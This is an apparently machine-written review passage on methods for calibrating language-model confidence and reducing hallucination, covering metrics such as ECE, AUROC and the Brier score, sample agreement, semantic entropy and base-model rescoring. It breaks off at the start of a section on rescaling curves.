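# Training-based and training-free methods for calibrating language models and reducing hallucination: when extra training helps

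## Calibration, hallucination and what counts as training

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which developers set during training and normally don't change once the model is in use. Such models tend to answer in the same fluent tone whether they are right or wrong. Some researchers therefore attach a confidence to each answer, a number between 0 and 1 meant to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Others try to make the model give fewer wrong answers. Both groups can use the model as it is or train it further, and it is not obvious when the extra training is worthwhile.

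### Hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost this wording, but usage varies a good deal. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the term for plausible falsehoods produced with too much confidence, and treat these as a special case of error. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the field has no settled operational definition. It proposes counting a statement as a hallucination if an expert judges it incoherent, incorrect or unverified and it comes without qualifying language.

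The word "unsupported" covers cases that "false" misses. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang (2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question about who holds it today. Copying the name is faithful to the passage but factually wrong, while a newer name may be correct but unsupported by the passage. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) also has a category for answers whose every statement is true but which the model reached by flawed reasoning or without proper evidence, which an answer key cannot detect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* that most evaluations of confidence use short questions with a known answer. In that setting, a hallucination is a wrong answer given without a hedge.

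A hallucination must also be presented as fact, so a wrong date offered with "I am about 30% sure" is still an error but hardly a hallucination. A developer can therefore reduce hallucinations by getting more answers right, but also by having the model decline to answer or qualify what it says, neither of which produces more right answers.

### Two tasks that come apart

In the notation of Hu and colleagues, a confidence estimate is a score s(x, a) that should approximate the probability that answer a to question x is correct. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which measures how widely a model's possible answers to x are spread and does not refer to any single answer. For example, a model asked to name a river in France may give many different answers, all of them correct. Its uncertainty is then high, but its confidence in each answer should also be high.

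Reducing false answers means changing what reaches the user. Since a system may decline some questions, one error rate will not describe it, and Huang uses three quantities:

- coverage, C = Pr(answered)
- error among answered questions, R_sel = Pr(wrong | answered)
- error per submitted question, R_joint = Pr(wrong and answered) = C × R_sel

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four wrong, so that C is 1 and both error rates are 0.4. If it instead declines half of all questions at random, R_joint falls to 0.2 on average, while R_sel stays at 0.4. A paper could report this as "half as many hallucinations", even though the answers the model still gives are no more likely to be correct.

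Good calibration does not guarantee few hallucinations, or vice versa. As Hu and colleagues note, a well-calibrated model that is 70% confident is wrong 30% of the time. Calibration does not require that error rate to be any lower. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, add that a model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it outputs. Conversely, if access to a search engine raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 80% but the model states 95% confidence throughout, it makes fewer errors and remains overconfident.

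Calibration and hallucination reduction overlap in abstention, where a system declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. For abstention to work, wrong answers mainly need to receive lower confidence scores than right ones.

### Calibration, discrimination and their formulas

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines perfect calibration as Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, so about 80 of 100 answers given a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the scale used for the confidence scores.

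The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to bin size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

For discrimination the usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

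AUROC = Pr(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ Pr(s_right = s_wrong)

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence sᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score.

A small example shows how much these measures can differ. A model answers ten questions and gets six right. Method A assigns a confidence of 0.60 to every answer. Method B assigns 0.95 to each of the six right answers and 0.90 to each of the four wrong ones.

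| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0 | 0.33 (or 0.39, see below) |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.33 |

All of Method A's answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so its ECE is zero. Its AUROC is 0.5 because all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties. Method B has an AUROC of 1 because the right answer has the higher confidence in all 24 pairs. Its average confidence is 0.93 and its accuracy is 0.60, so its ECE is 0.33 if the top bin runs from 0.9 to 1.0 with both ends included. Under the convention of Guo and colleagues, a value on a boundary belongs to the lower bin, so 0.90 and 0.95 fall into separate bins and the ECE becomes 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39. This difference comes only from the treatment of one boundary, so ECE figures from papers that bin differently may not be comparable.

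A scores better than B on ECE and the Brier score, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check. B is ideal for that, because any threshold between 0.90 and 0.95 keeps all six right answers and drops all four wrong ones.

B is also easy to repair. A curve fitted to labelled examples can map 0.95 to 1 and 0.90 to 0, which brings both ECE and Brier score to zero on these ten answers. The curve must do more than pull numbers toward or away from 0.5, since that would leave both of B's values above 0.5. A curve can't improve A, because it would still give every answer the same value, and 0.60 is already the best single value. Improving A requires a new signal from more samples, the model's internals or training.

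The Brier score mixes both properties, and some algebra shows how. Group the answers by stated confidence, write ā for overall accuracy and wₖ for the share of answers in group k. Then

Brier = Σₖ wₖ (confₖ − accₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ (accₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

where the first term is miscalibration, the second rewards separation of right from wrong, and the third depends only on how often the model is right. For A the terms are 0, 0 and 0.24. For B they are 0.3255, 0.24 and 0.24. Rescaling can remove B's large first term, and what remains cancels. A Brier score on its own does not reveal which term is to blame, and the third term means that two models with different accuracy are hard to compare by Brier score at all.

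Method A's constant confidence of 0.60 probably comes from a set of answers that someone has already marked. An excellent ECE may reflect only knowledge of the average accuracy, and it lasts only while that average stays the same. On harder questions where the model gets 30% right, the same constant has an ECE of 0.30.

Real methods show milder versions of this conflict. Meyer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. They compared the confidence the model stated with each answer against P(True), which comes from a follow-up call asking for the probability that the answer is true. P(True) had the better AUROC (0.959 against 0.937) but the worse ECE (0.075 against 0.048) and Brier score (0.061 against 0.049). With only eight wrong answers in the sample, these gaps are too small to establish which method is better, but they show that the ranking can depend on the metric.

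Incorrect labels can distort measured calibration as much as a badly chosen metric, because a model appears overconfident when its confident, correct answers are marked wrong. In the same study, automatic matching against the answer key marked several correct answers wrong, and fixing these labels by hand raised measured accuracy by three to four points.

Hu and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for major models released since GPT-4 and found no calibration metrics in any of them. GPT-4's report was the last to include calibration curves.

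### What each method consumes

Comparing methods by what they require is more informative than the usual division into "training-free" and "training-based". The four most important requirements are labels that mark answers right or wrong, changes to the model's weights, the number of generations per question once the system is in use, and access to the model beyond its text output. The deepest access short of the weights is to hidden states, the numerical activations inside the network as it processes text.

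| Method | Right/wrong labels | Weights change | Generations per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence (the model states a number) | No | No | One | Text |
| P(True) | No | No | One, plus a check | Text or token probabilities |
| Sample agreement (share of samples giving the chosen answer) | No | No | Several | Text |
| Temperature scaling (one-parameter rescaling of scores) | Yes | No | As for the score it rescales | Scores, usually from token probabilities |
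| Probe (small classifier on hidden states) | Usually | No | One | Hidden states |
| Fine-tuning on right/wrong labels | Yes | Yes | One | Weights |
| Fine-tuning on sampled agreement | No | Yes | One, after many in training | Weights |
| Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward | Usually | Yes | One | Weights |

The division between training-based and training-free methods fails in the middle rows. Temperature scaling and related methods must be fitted on held-out labelled examples, but the network's parameters stay fixed, as Guo and colleagues describe, so it is unclear whether this counts as training. *REHEARSE* (2025), which presents a method for calibrating stated confidence at inference time, leaves temperature scaling out of its comparison because using labels would break its rule of zero training and zero supervision. Meyer and colleagues are stricter and allow no token probabilities,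 hidden states or learned calibrator.

Fine-tuning on sampled agreement also doesn't fit the division between training-based and training-free methods neatly, because it changes the model's weights without anyone labelling claims as true or false. In one procedure that Li and colleagues describe, researchers split a model's long answers into single claims, turn each claim into a question, ask the model each question several times and measure how far the replies agree. They then train the model to prefer answers whose claims score higher. This requires computation instead of annotation, and it treats the model's consistent errors as correct during training.

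Surveys disagree about probes for much the same reason. Li and colleagues classify them as training-based because the probe must be trained, although the language model stays frozen. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, reserve "training-based" for methods that fine-tune the model and list work on hidden activations as training-free. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) puts probing in a separate class, alongside uncertainty estimation and confidence calibration. If a reader takes "training-based methods do better" from one survey but uses another's definition, the claim may refer to different methods.

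A finer classification than training-based versus training-free helps. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) classifies 35 methods by the kind of signal, single or multiple samples, model access, and reliance on training. Only seven rely on training, which in this paper means fitting a comparatively small model. One of the seven is a probe that learns to predict semantic entropy, the spread of sampled answers across groups with the same meaning, so even there "training" need not involve right/wrong labels. Model access is also ambiguous. The paper lists P(True) as black-box, meaning text output is enough, whereas *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which presents a software library of such methods, lists it as white-box. Both labels are defensible, since one can read off the probability of the token "True" or ask the question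 repeatedly and count how often the model answers "True".

Huang grades methods by how much preparation they need, instead of asking only whether they involve training. T0 methods use existing components directly, T1 methods estimate a statistic, a threshold or a set of directions from example data, T2 methods fit an auxiliary component such as a probe, and T3 methods update the model itself. He treats T0 and T1 as the training-free core, and 12 of his 44 core studies are at T1. One is there only because its developers chose the network layers using validation data. This strictness is useful because a "training-free" method whose prompt, threshold or number of samples someone tuned on labelled questions has used labels too, and a rival without those labels is at a disadvantage.

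Three terms distinguish these cases. A training-free method leaves the model's weights unchanged and fits nothing to labelled data. A fitted add-on is a small component, such as a rescaling curve or a probe, fitted to data while the model's weights stay fixed. A trained method changes the weights, by supervised fine-tuning (further training on example outputs) or by reinforcement learning (training on a reward for the model's own outputs). Fitted add-ons can weaken the case for trained methods. If a rescaling curve fitted to a few hundred labels achieves what fine-tuning on the same labels achieves, then the gain came from the labels and changing the weights was unnecessary.

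The surveys roughly agree on what to expect. Wang and colleagues write that training-based methods can calibrate well on the kind of question they trained on, but need substantial annotation and often carry over poorly to other domains. Kang and colleagues say much the same of supervised methods, and describe unsupervised ones as more robust and often less demanding of compute. That compute advantage holds only up to a certain volume of use, because a method that draws ten samples per question must generate ten answers each time, whereas fine-tuning mostly uses its extra compute once.

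A comparison of training with a training-free method therefore has to specify what is measured, since calibration, discrimination and the number of false answers can differ in whether they improve or get worse. It also has to specify the budget of labels, samples and training, and whether the test data are of the same kind as the data used for fitting.

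## Confidence read from an unmodified model

A developer can estimate an unmodified model's confidence without labelled data or a training budget. This estimate is the baseline for every more expensive method, because training is worthwhile only if it does better. The most widely used method is to ask the model the same question several times.

### Sample agreement and semantic entropy

Because a language model usually draws its tokens at random, a repeated question can get different answers. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues built a method on this in 2022 and called it self-consistency. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, restate it: sample several chains of reasoning, extract the final answer from each, and report the most frequent one. This majority vote is a way of choosing an answer. Sample agreement turns the same samples into a confidence:

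1. Sample N answers at a temperature above zero. The temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token.
2. Group the answers by meaning.
3. Choose an answer to report, usually from the largest group.
4. Use that group's share of the N samples as the confidence.

In the notation of Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, with ā as the chosen answer and aᵢ as the answer in sample i,

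Agree(ā) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = ā)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not.

A program can easily group answers to a mathematics problem by comparing the final numbers. Free text is harder to group because answers with different wording, such as "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", can mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) used a natural language inference model, a small classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, and grouped two answers together if each implied the other. Answers of several paragraphs never match as a whole, so Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) score the similarity of each pair in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*. They compare the two answers by overall impression, by sentence, by claim, or by the names that both contain.

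Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed further, uses all the groups instead of only the chosen one:

SE(x) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of samples in group k or, in another version, the total probability that the model assigns to the sampled answers in that group. The entropy is 0 if all samples agree and log N if all differ. It measures uncertainty about the question, so every possible answer to that question gets the same score. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) also checks sampled answers against each other. According to *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025), one version of it reduces to one minus the average degree to which the samples imply one another.

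Suppose ten samples for "What is the capital of Australia?" give Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. Agreement is 0.7. With natural logarithms, semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80, out of a maximum of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Lyu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also tried other ways to turn the counts into a confidence. The table shows the results for this question and for another where the three minority samples all differ.

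| Score | Counts 7, 2, 1 | Counts 7, 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Share of largest group minus share of runner-up | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| One minus (number of groups / N) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Product of the largest group's win rates against each other group | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| One minus entropy divided by the log of the number of groups | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Semantic entropy (high means uncertain) | 0.80 | 0.94 |

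The scores differ on which of the two questions is safer. Even the two based on entropy differ, because one of them divides by the log of the number of groups, which makes a fourth group count for less. Across all the scores, the same ten samples can score anywhere from 0.27 to 0.70, so an ECE for "self-consistency" depends heavily on the formula used.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of agreement. If the model gives an answer with true probability q, the share of N independent samples with that answer has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/N). For q = 0.7 and N = 10 this is √0.021 ≈ 0.14, so a share of 0.5 or 0.9 would not be unusual. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The estimate is also biased upward, because it uses whichever group of answers is largest in the sample. A model that splits evenly between two answers has a true agreement of 0.5, but the larger group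 in ten samples averages 0.62.

### Repetition is not correctness

More samples would remove that noise, but the estimate would converge on how often the model repeats an answer. The procedure never compares answers with the truth, so it doesn't guarantee calibration.

Xue and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict text concentrates its probability on one answer if it has learned that answer, and otherwise spreads it over plausible answers. If so, agreement among the model's answers should distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But that is no reason to expect answers repeated 70% of the time to be right 70% of the time.

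Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which has nothing to do with the model's knowledge. If a one-token answer has probability 0.7 at temperature 1 and the only alternative has 0.3, the expected agreement is 0.7. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which raises the expected agreement to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84. At temperature zero, agreement is 1 on every question. Lyu and colleagues sampled at 0.4, while Wang and colleagues used 0.6 for base models and 1.0 for instruction-tuned ones, so there is little point in directly comparing the two papers' calibration errors.

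### Signals from a single answer

Several other signals need only one generated answer, sometimes with a short follow-up.

Token probability measures confidence using the probabilities that the model computes for each token as it writes. One can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, average them, or take their geometric mean. Five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have an average of 0.9 but a product of 0.59, so the product penalizes long answers. Token probability also depends on wording. If the model could state the same fact in several ways, each version gets only part of the probability, whereas measuring agreement between answers counts them together.

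Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True), the follow-up question about whether the model's own answer is true. The prompt can include solved examples, or other sampled answers for comparison. Including sampled answers brings back the extra compute that sampling requires.

Verbalized confidence needs no access to probabilities. Tian and colleagues (2023) and Xiong and colleagues (2023) studied prompts that ask the model to state a confidence along with its answer. Xiong and colleagues also combined this request with sampling. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested a version that divides the sum of the stated confidences for the majority answer by the sum of all the stated confidences. If four samples state 90% for one answer and a fifth states 90% for another, the result is 0.8. The result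 depends mostly on how often the majority answer is repeated, since for a model that always states the same confidence, it equals the share of samples that gave that answer.

The fourth signal relies on a model's history. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions, with example responses and reinforcement learning. In Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, the post-trained model writes the answer and the base model scores it. With yₜ as the t-th of T tokens in the answer, the confidence is

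c(x, y) = (1/T) Σₜ P_base(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Reading confidence from the base model takes one pass of that model over existing text and requires no labels. It requires the base model's weights or at least its token probabilities, which rules out most commercial models. Tan and colleagues reduce the compute by learning a linear map from the post-trained model's last hidden states to those of the base model. Under the definitions used here, this map is a fitted add-on, although fitting it requires only questions, without marked answers.

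### How the signals compare

Lyu and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with eleven models and nine datasets covering math word problems, multi-step questions, planning and reasoning about relations. They drew 40 samples per question and averaged Brier scores over datasets and five prompt styles. On Codex, an OpenAI model for code, the average Brier score was 0.151 for agreement among samples, 0.179 for P(True) with eight examples, 0.209 for token probability and 0.249 for a verbalized percentage.

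Lyu and colleagues compared agreement with all the other methods only on Codex. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not expose the necessary probabilities, so the comparison there is with verbalized confidence alone. Agreement scored better, with 0.221 against 0.271 on GPT-3.5 and 0.119 against 0.154 on GPT-4. For the open models, the comparison is only with token probability, to save computation. Agreement again scored better, with 0.154 against 0.252 on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA and 0.202 against 0.514 on Olmo-7B.

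Some of these competing methods are weak baselines. A constant confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the accuracy, so verbalized confidence on Codex did no better than giving "50%" for every answer, and token probability on Olmo did far worse. The comparison with P(True) on Codex comes closest to a test against a strong baseline. All the models are also several generations old.

Results on other metrics can differ considerably. Wang and colleagues tested Mixtral-8×7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. P(True) had a better ECE than agreement (0.070 against 0.173) but a worse Brier score (0.201 against 0.156). They attribute P(True)'s good ECE to its scores clustering in a few bins, a milder case of constant confidence.

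Hobelsberger and colleagues also reported AUROC, using Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. They tested agreement on two of their four datasets, TriviaQA (general trivia) and SQuAD (questions about a supplied passage). The table also includes CoCoA, a method by Vashurin and colleagues (2025) that multiplies an answer's negative log probability by the answer's average dissimilarity to other samples.

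| Method | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: ECE | SQuAD: AUROC | SQuAD: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, one answer | 0.700 | 0.309 | 0.573 | 0.124 |
| Agreement, five samples | 0.793 | 0.134 | 0.758 | 0.149 |
| Sequence probability | 0.841 | 0.147 | 0.836 | 0.122 |
| CoCoA, ten samples | 0.841 | 0.167 | 0.844 | 0.062 |

On both datasets, sequence probability separated right from wrong answers better than agreement did, with a fraction of the compute. The comparison is imperfect, though, because it measures agreement as the average similarity between pairs of samples, and the methods scored different sets of answers. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 0.51 for the answers scored by agreement and 0.61 for those scored by sequence probability. The ECE figures for sequence probability and CoCoA also use raw scores rescaled to span 0 to 1 across the whole test set, so each answer's confidence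 depends on the others.

Still, these results can be reconciled with those of Lyu and colleagues. The Brier score penalizes overconfidence, and raw token probabilities are usually overconfident, so a signal can rank answers well but have a poor Brier score. On GSM8K, Hobelsberger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.838 for sequence probability, which suggests that it ranks well on some reasoning problems too. The form of the answer also matters. If the answer is a single token and the temperature is 1, agreement between samples only estimates that token's probability, with added sampling error. Agreement is more useful when many wordings or lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, because it adds up their probabilities.

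Token probability and agreement perform almost equally well in a larger model. In their study of questions with multiple correct answers, Wang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on questions with one correct answer. Length-normalized token probability reached an AUROC of 80.9%, agreement 80.2%, semantic entropy 78.9%, P(True) 72.9% and verbalized confidence 58.4%.

A single stated confidence ranks last or nearly last in most of these comparisons. On GSM8K, the 3-billion-parameter Llama stated an average confidence of 98.8% but got 65% right, with an AUROC of 0.548. Combining five stated confidences raised the AUROC to 0.736. However, much of this evidence comes from small and older models. The ranking may not hold for current large models, since Meyer and colleagues measured a high AUROC for Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence.

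For long answers, the better method depends on the task. Huang and colleagues compared pairwise similarity between sampled answers with repeated self-evaluation, in which the model grades its own answer several times. They measured the correlation between confidence and answer quality, averaged over five models. Similarity was well ahead on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions (46.8 against 16.3, in percent), and on QAMPARI, whose answers are lists of entities (39.1 against 21.9). Self-evaluation was slightly ahead on open-ended explanations (26.9 against 24.9) and on news summaries (19.2 against 15.5). Two good summaries of the same article can include different details, so differences between sampled summaries are weaker evidence of error.

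### What post-training does to these signals

Tan and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of three model families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2, on TriviaQA. In all three, post-training made token probabilities less well calibrated and shifted them toward overconfidence. Olmo 2 has public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. The ECE of its token probabilities rose from 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.196 after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and to 0.212 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards an answer only if a checker marks it correct.

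Other signals became better calibrated over the same stages, with ECE falling from 0.300 to 0.205 for verbalized confidence and from 0.258 to 0.191 for semantic entropy. The finding that post-training worsens calibration therefore applies to token probabilities, and a developer who measures confidence another way may see an improvement. Agreement did get worse with post-training in Lyu and colleagues' data. Its Brier score on an earlier Olmo model rose from 0.202 for the base model to 0.239 after instruction tuning and 0.268 after preference training. This result comes from one model family on reasoning tasks, and changes in accuracy also affect a Brier score.

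Re-scoring with the base model recovers much of the lost calibration. These are the ECE figures for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a harder set drawn from real search queries:

| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability, post-trained model | 0.173 | 0.453 |
| P(True) | 0.248 | 0.444 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.177 | 0.269 |
| Semantic entropy, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.244 | 0.493 |
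| Re-scoring with the base model | 0.031 | 0.246 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to labels | 0.023 | 0.046 |

On TriviaQA, the label-free method calibrates nearly as well as temperature scaling. On Natural Questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 25 percentage points with the label-free method and fewer than 5 with temperature scaling. The base model is a good reference on some datasets but badly overconfident on others, and a developer without labels can't tell which case applies.

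The comparison has two gaps that matter when choosing a training-free method. It omits plain sample agreement, and semantic entropy is a poor substitute when measuring ECE because a rescaled entropy is not a probability. The main results also don't report AUROC, so they don't show whether the base model is better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones or only less overconfident about all of them.

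For multiple-choice questions, DACA (Luo and colleagues, 2025) calibrates a post-trained model by fitting a single temperature that brings its probabilities over the options as close as possible to the base model's. It uses only questions on which both models choose the same option, because the others can push the temperature so high that the post-trained model becomes underconfident. This discards a lot of data, since Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *SupportCal* that base and post-trained models disagreed on a median of 28.9% of medical exam questions and 46.7% of mathematics questions.

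SupportCal keeps the disagreements but gives them less weight. Each one gets a weight between 0 and 1, which is high only if the base model and some other pretrained models assign the post-trained model's choice nearly as much probability as their own top choice. Averaged over twelve models on the medical questions, ECE fell from 6.65 percentage points with DACA to about 5.1 with SupportCal. DACA had already produced most of the improvement over no correction. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, ECE was 38.0 points without correction, 5.4 with DACA and 4.5 with SupportCal. Like the linear map in BaseCal, DACA and SupportCal are add-ons fitted without labels. They can't change which option the model selects, so the number of false answers stays the same.

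### Where agreement fails

Agreement between samples helps detect errors when wrong answers vary, but some wrong answers stay the same. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's temperature-zero answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, on trivia and science questions. Errors that vary between samples became much rarer as models grew, while consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. If that pattern continues, consistent errors will make up a growing share of the remaining errors, and agreement will become a weaker detector as models improve.

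A simple bound shows how much this can cost. A consistent error has the maximum agreement of 1, so a right answer can at best tie with it, and a tie counts one half in the AUROC. If a fraction c of all errors are consistent, then

AUROC ≤ 1 − c/2

With c = 0.4, agreement cannot exceed 0.8 even if it handles every other error perfectly. Drawing more samples helps only with errors that looked consistent by chance.

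Tan and colleagues measured the effect on four models and two datasets by pairing right answers with only one type of error at a time. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on consistent ones. The low scores on consistent errors follow almost directly from the definition, since the researchers selected these errors for having no spread. The results for token probability and P(True) are more informative because neither signal depends on spread. Token probability fell from 0.65 to 0.86 on varying errors to 0.46 to 0.63 on consistent ones, and P(True) fell from 0.67 to 0.85 to 0.53 to 0.75. Asking the model to judge its answer, as P(True) does, therefore gives a little information about consistent errors, where agreement gives none.

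On hard factual questions, self-consistency can rank answers fairly well but greatly overstate confidence. SimpleQA Verified consists of short questions about obscure facts, which most models get wrong. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) averaged results over 16 models on this benchmark and found that self-consistency had an ECE of 0.393 and an AUROC of 0.792. Models repeat wrong answers on these questions often enough that an agreement of 0.6, for example, implies a much lower chance of being correct than it would on easy trivia. Self-reported confidence was worse on both measures, with an ECE of 0.778 and an AUROC of 0.490.

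If a question has several right answers, confidence based on agreement between samples can be too low. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Of 20 samples, 12 say ibuprofen and 6 say acetaminophen. All 18 are correct, but acetaminophen gets a confidence of only 0.3. To measure the effect, they built a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers, using the same templates throughout to keep difficulty similar.

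For Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one correct answer to 61.7% on those with six, while average agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. Agreement was about 3 points above accuracy on the single-answer questions and 26 points below it on the six-answer ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, agreement fell by only 5.6 points, compared with 15.4 for the 70B model, probably because the smaller model has learned fewer of the valid answers and so alternates between them less. P(True) fell by only about 4 points, since it scores one answer by itself, but it was overconfident throughout.

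Discrimination gets worse mainly when a test mixes these questions. The AUROC of agreement was 80.2% on single-answer questions and 75.3% on a mixture of all four types. Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers, instead of counting only those that agree with the chosen one. This raised the AUROC on the mixture to 76.7%. With this method, ibuprofen and acetaminophen together count as evidence that the model knows the subject. Two confident wrong answers would count too, which may be why the gain is small.

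### The ceiling of repeated sampling, and ways past it

These failures could mean that existing formulas make poor use of the samples, or that the samples do not contain the needed information. To find out which, Xue and colleagues took ten samples for each question and built a 10 × 10 table of how strongly each sample implies each of the others. Semantic entropy, the average-similarity version of SelfCheckGPT and several related methods are all fixed formulas applied to this table. Xue and colleagues then used labels to train a small neural network to predict from the same table whether the answer was wrong. The network's performance is an estimate of the best that any formula could do with the table.

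On three models and two datasets, the best fixed formula came very close to the trained network in AUROC, so labels did little to improve how well agreement between samples separates right answers from wrong ones. However, the best formula varied by setting, and choosing it takes some labelled validation data. A more powerful network, or one that could read the answers themselves, might also have done better. AUROC ignores scale, so the result doesn't show how much labels could improve calibration. For discrimination, it implies that a trained method can improve much on a fixed formula only if it uses information that agreement doesn't carry, such as hidden states or the content of the question.

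A second model can provide such information. In Tan and colleagues' data on consistent errors, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. Comparing two models' answers should therefore expose many errors that sampling one model misses. Xue and colleagues sampled ten answers from each model and took a weighted average of the distance among the first model's answers and the distance between the two sets. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest gains in AUROC averaged 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions.

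If the second model is much stronger than the first, a developer should also consider using its answers instead. The method is more interesting when a weaker model helps a stronger one, as happened on TriviaQA with Llama 3 70B as the model under test. Checking a 7-billion-parameter model against a 70-billion-parameter one adds about ten times the original computation. Xue and colleagues reduce this by calling the second model only when the first model's agreement is neither very high nor very low, but they still had to call it on 72% to 87% of questions to keep 95% of the gain. Skipping the questions with very high agreement also skips the consistent errors among them, which most need checking. This version is not strictly training-free, because it sets its cut-offs on labelled questions.

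Wu and colleagues use one model and vary the context. Before the question, they add a sentence that is on the same topic but irrelevant to the answer. In one example, they first remark that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career, then ask which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They sample 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and define confidence as one minus a normalized distance between the two sets of answers. The idea is that an answer the model has good grounds for should stay the same after an irrelevant remark, while a guess may change.

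On SimpleQA Verified, this lowered ECE from 0.393 to 0.166 and raised AUROC from 0.792 to 0.823. AUROC also rose by 0.015 to 0.08 on the other five benchmarks. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, it rose from 0.861 to 0.917. Rewording the question itself did worse than plain self-consistency on all six benchmarks, which Wu and colleagues attribute to paraphrases that change the question's meaning.

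The gain in AUROC is better evidence than the drop in ECE. The score is a rescaled distance, not an estimated probability, so a low ECE on one benchmark may partly reflect a scale that happens to suit that benchmark. The method also uses 60 samples, and Wu and colleagues report self-consistency with 30 but not with 60. The definition also allows a model that guesses at random among the same ten answers in both contexts to look perfectly consistent, given enough samples, because its two distributions are identical. A consistent error that persists despite the irrelevant remark also gets a high score, and catching it still requires a different model or a label.

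## Rescaling and probes fitted to a frozen model

A developer can use a few hundred answers marked right or wrong to improve a model's confidence score without changing its weights. One method fits a curve that converts the existing score into a better one, and another fits a probe that computes a new score from the model's hidden states. Both take little compute, so they are the natural baseline for fine-tuning on the same labels.

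### Three rescaling curves

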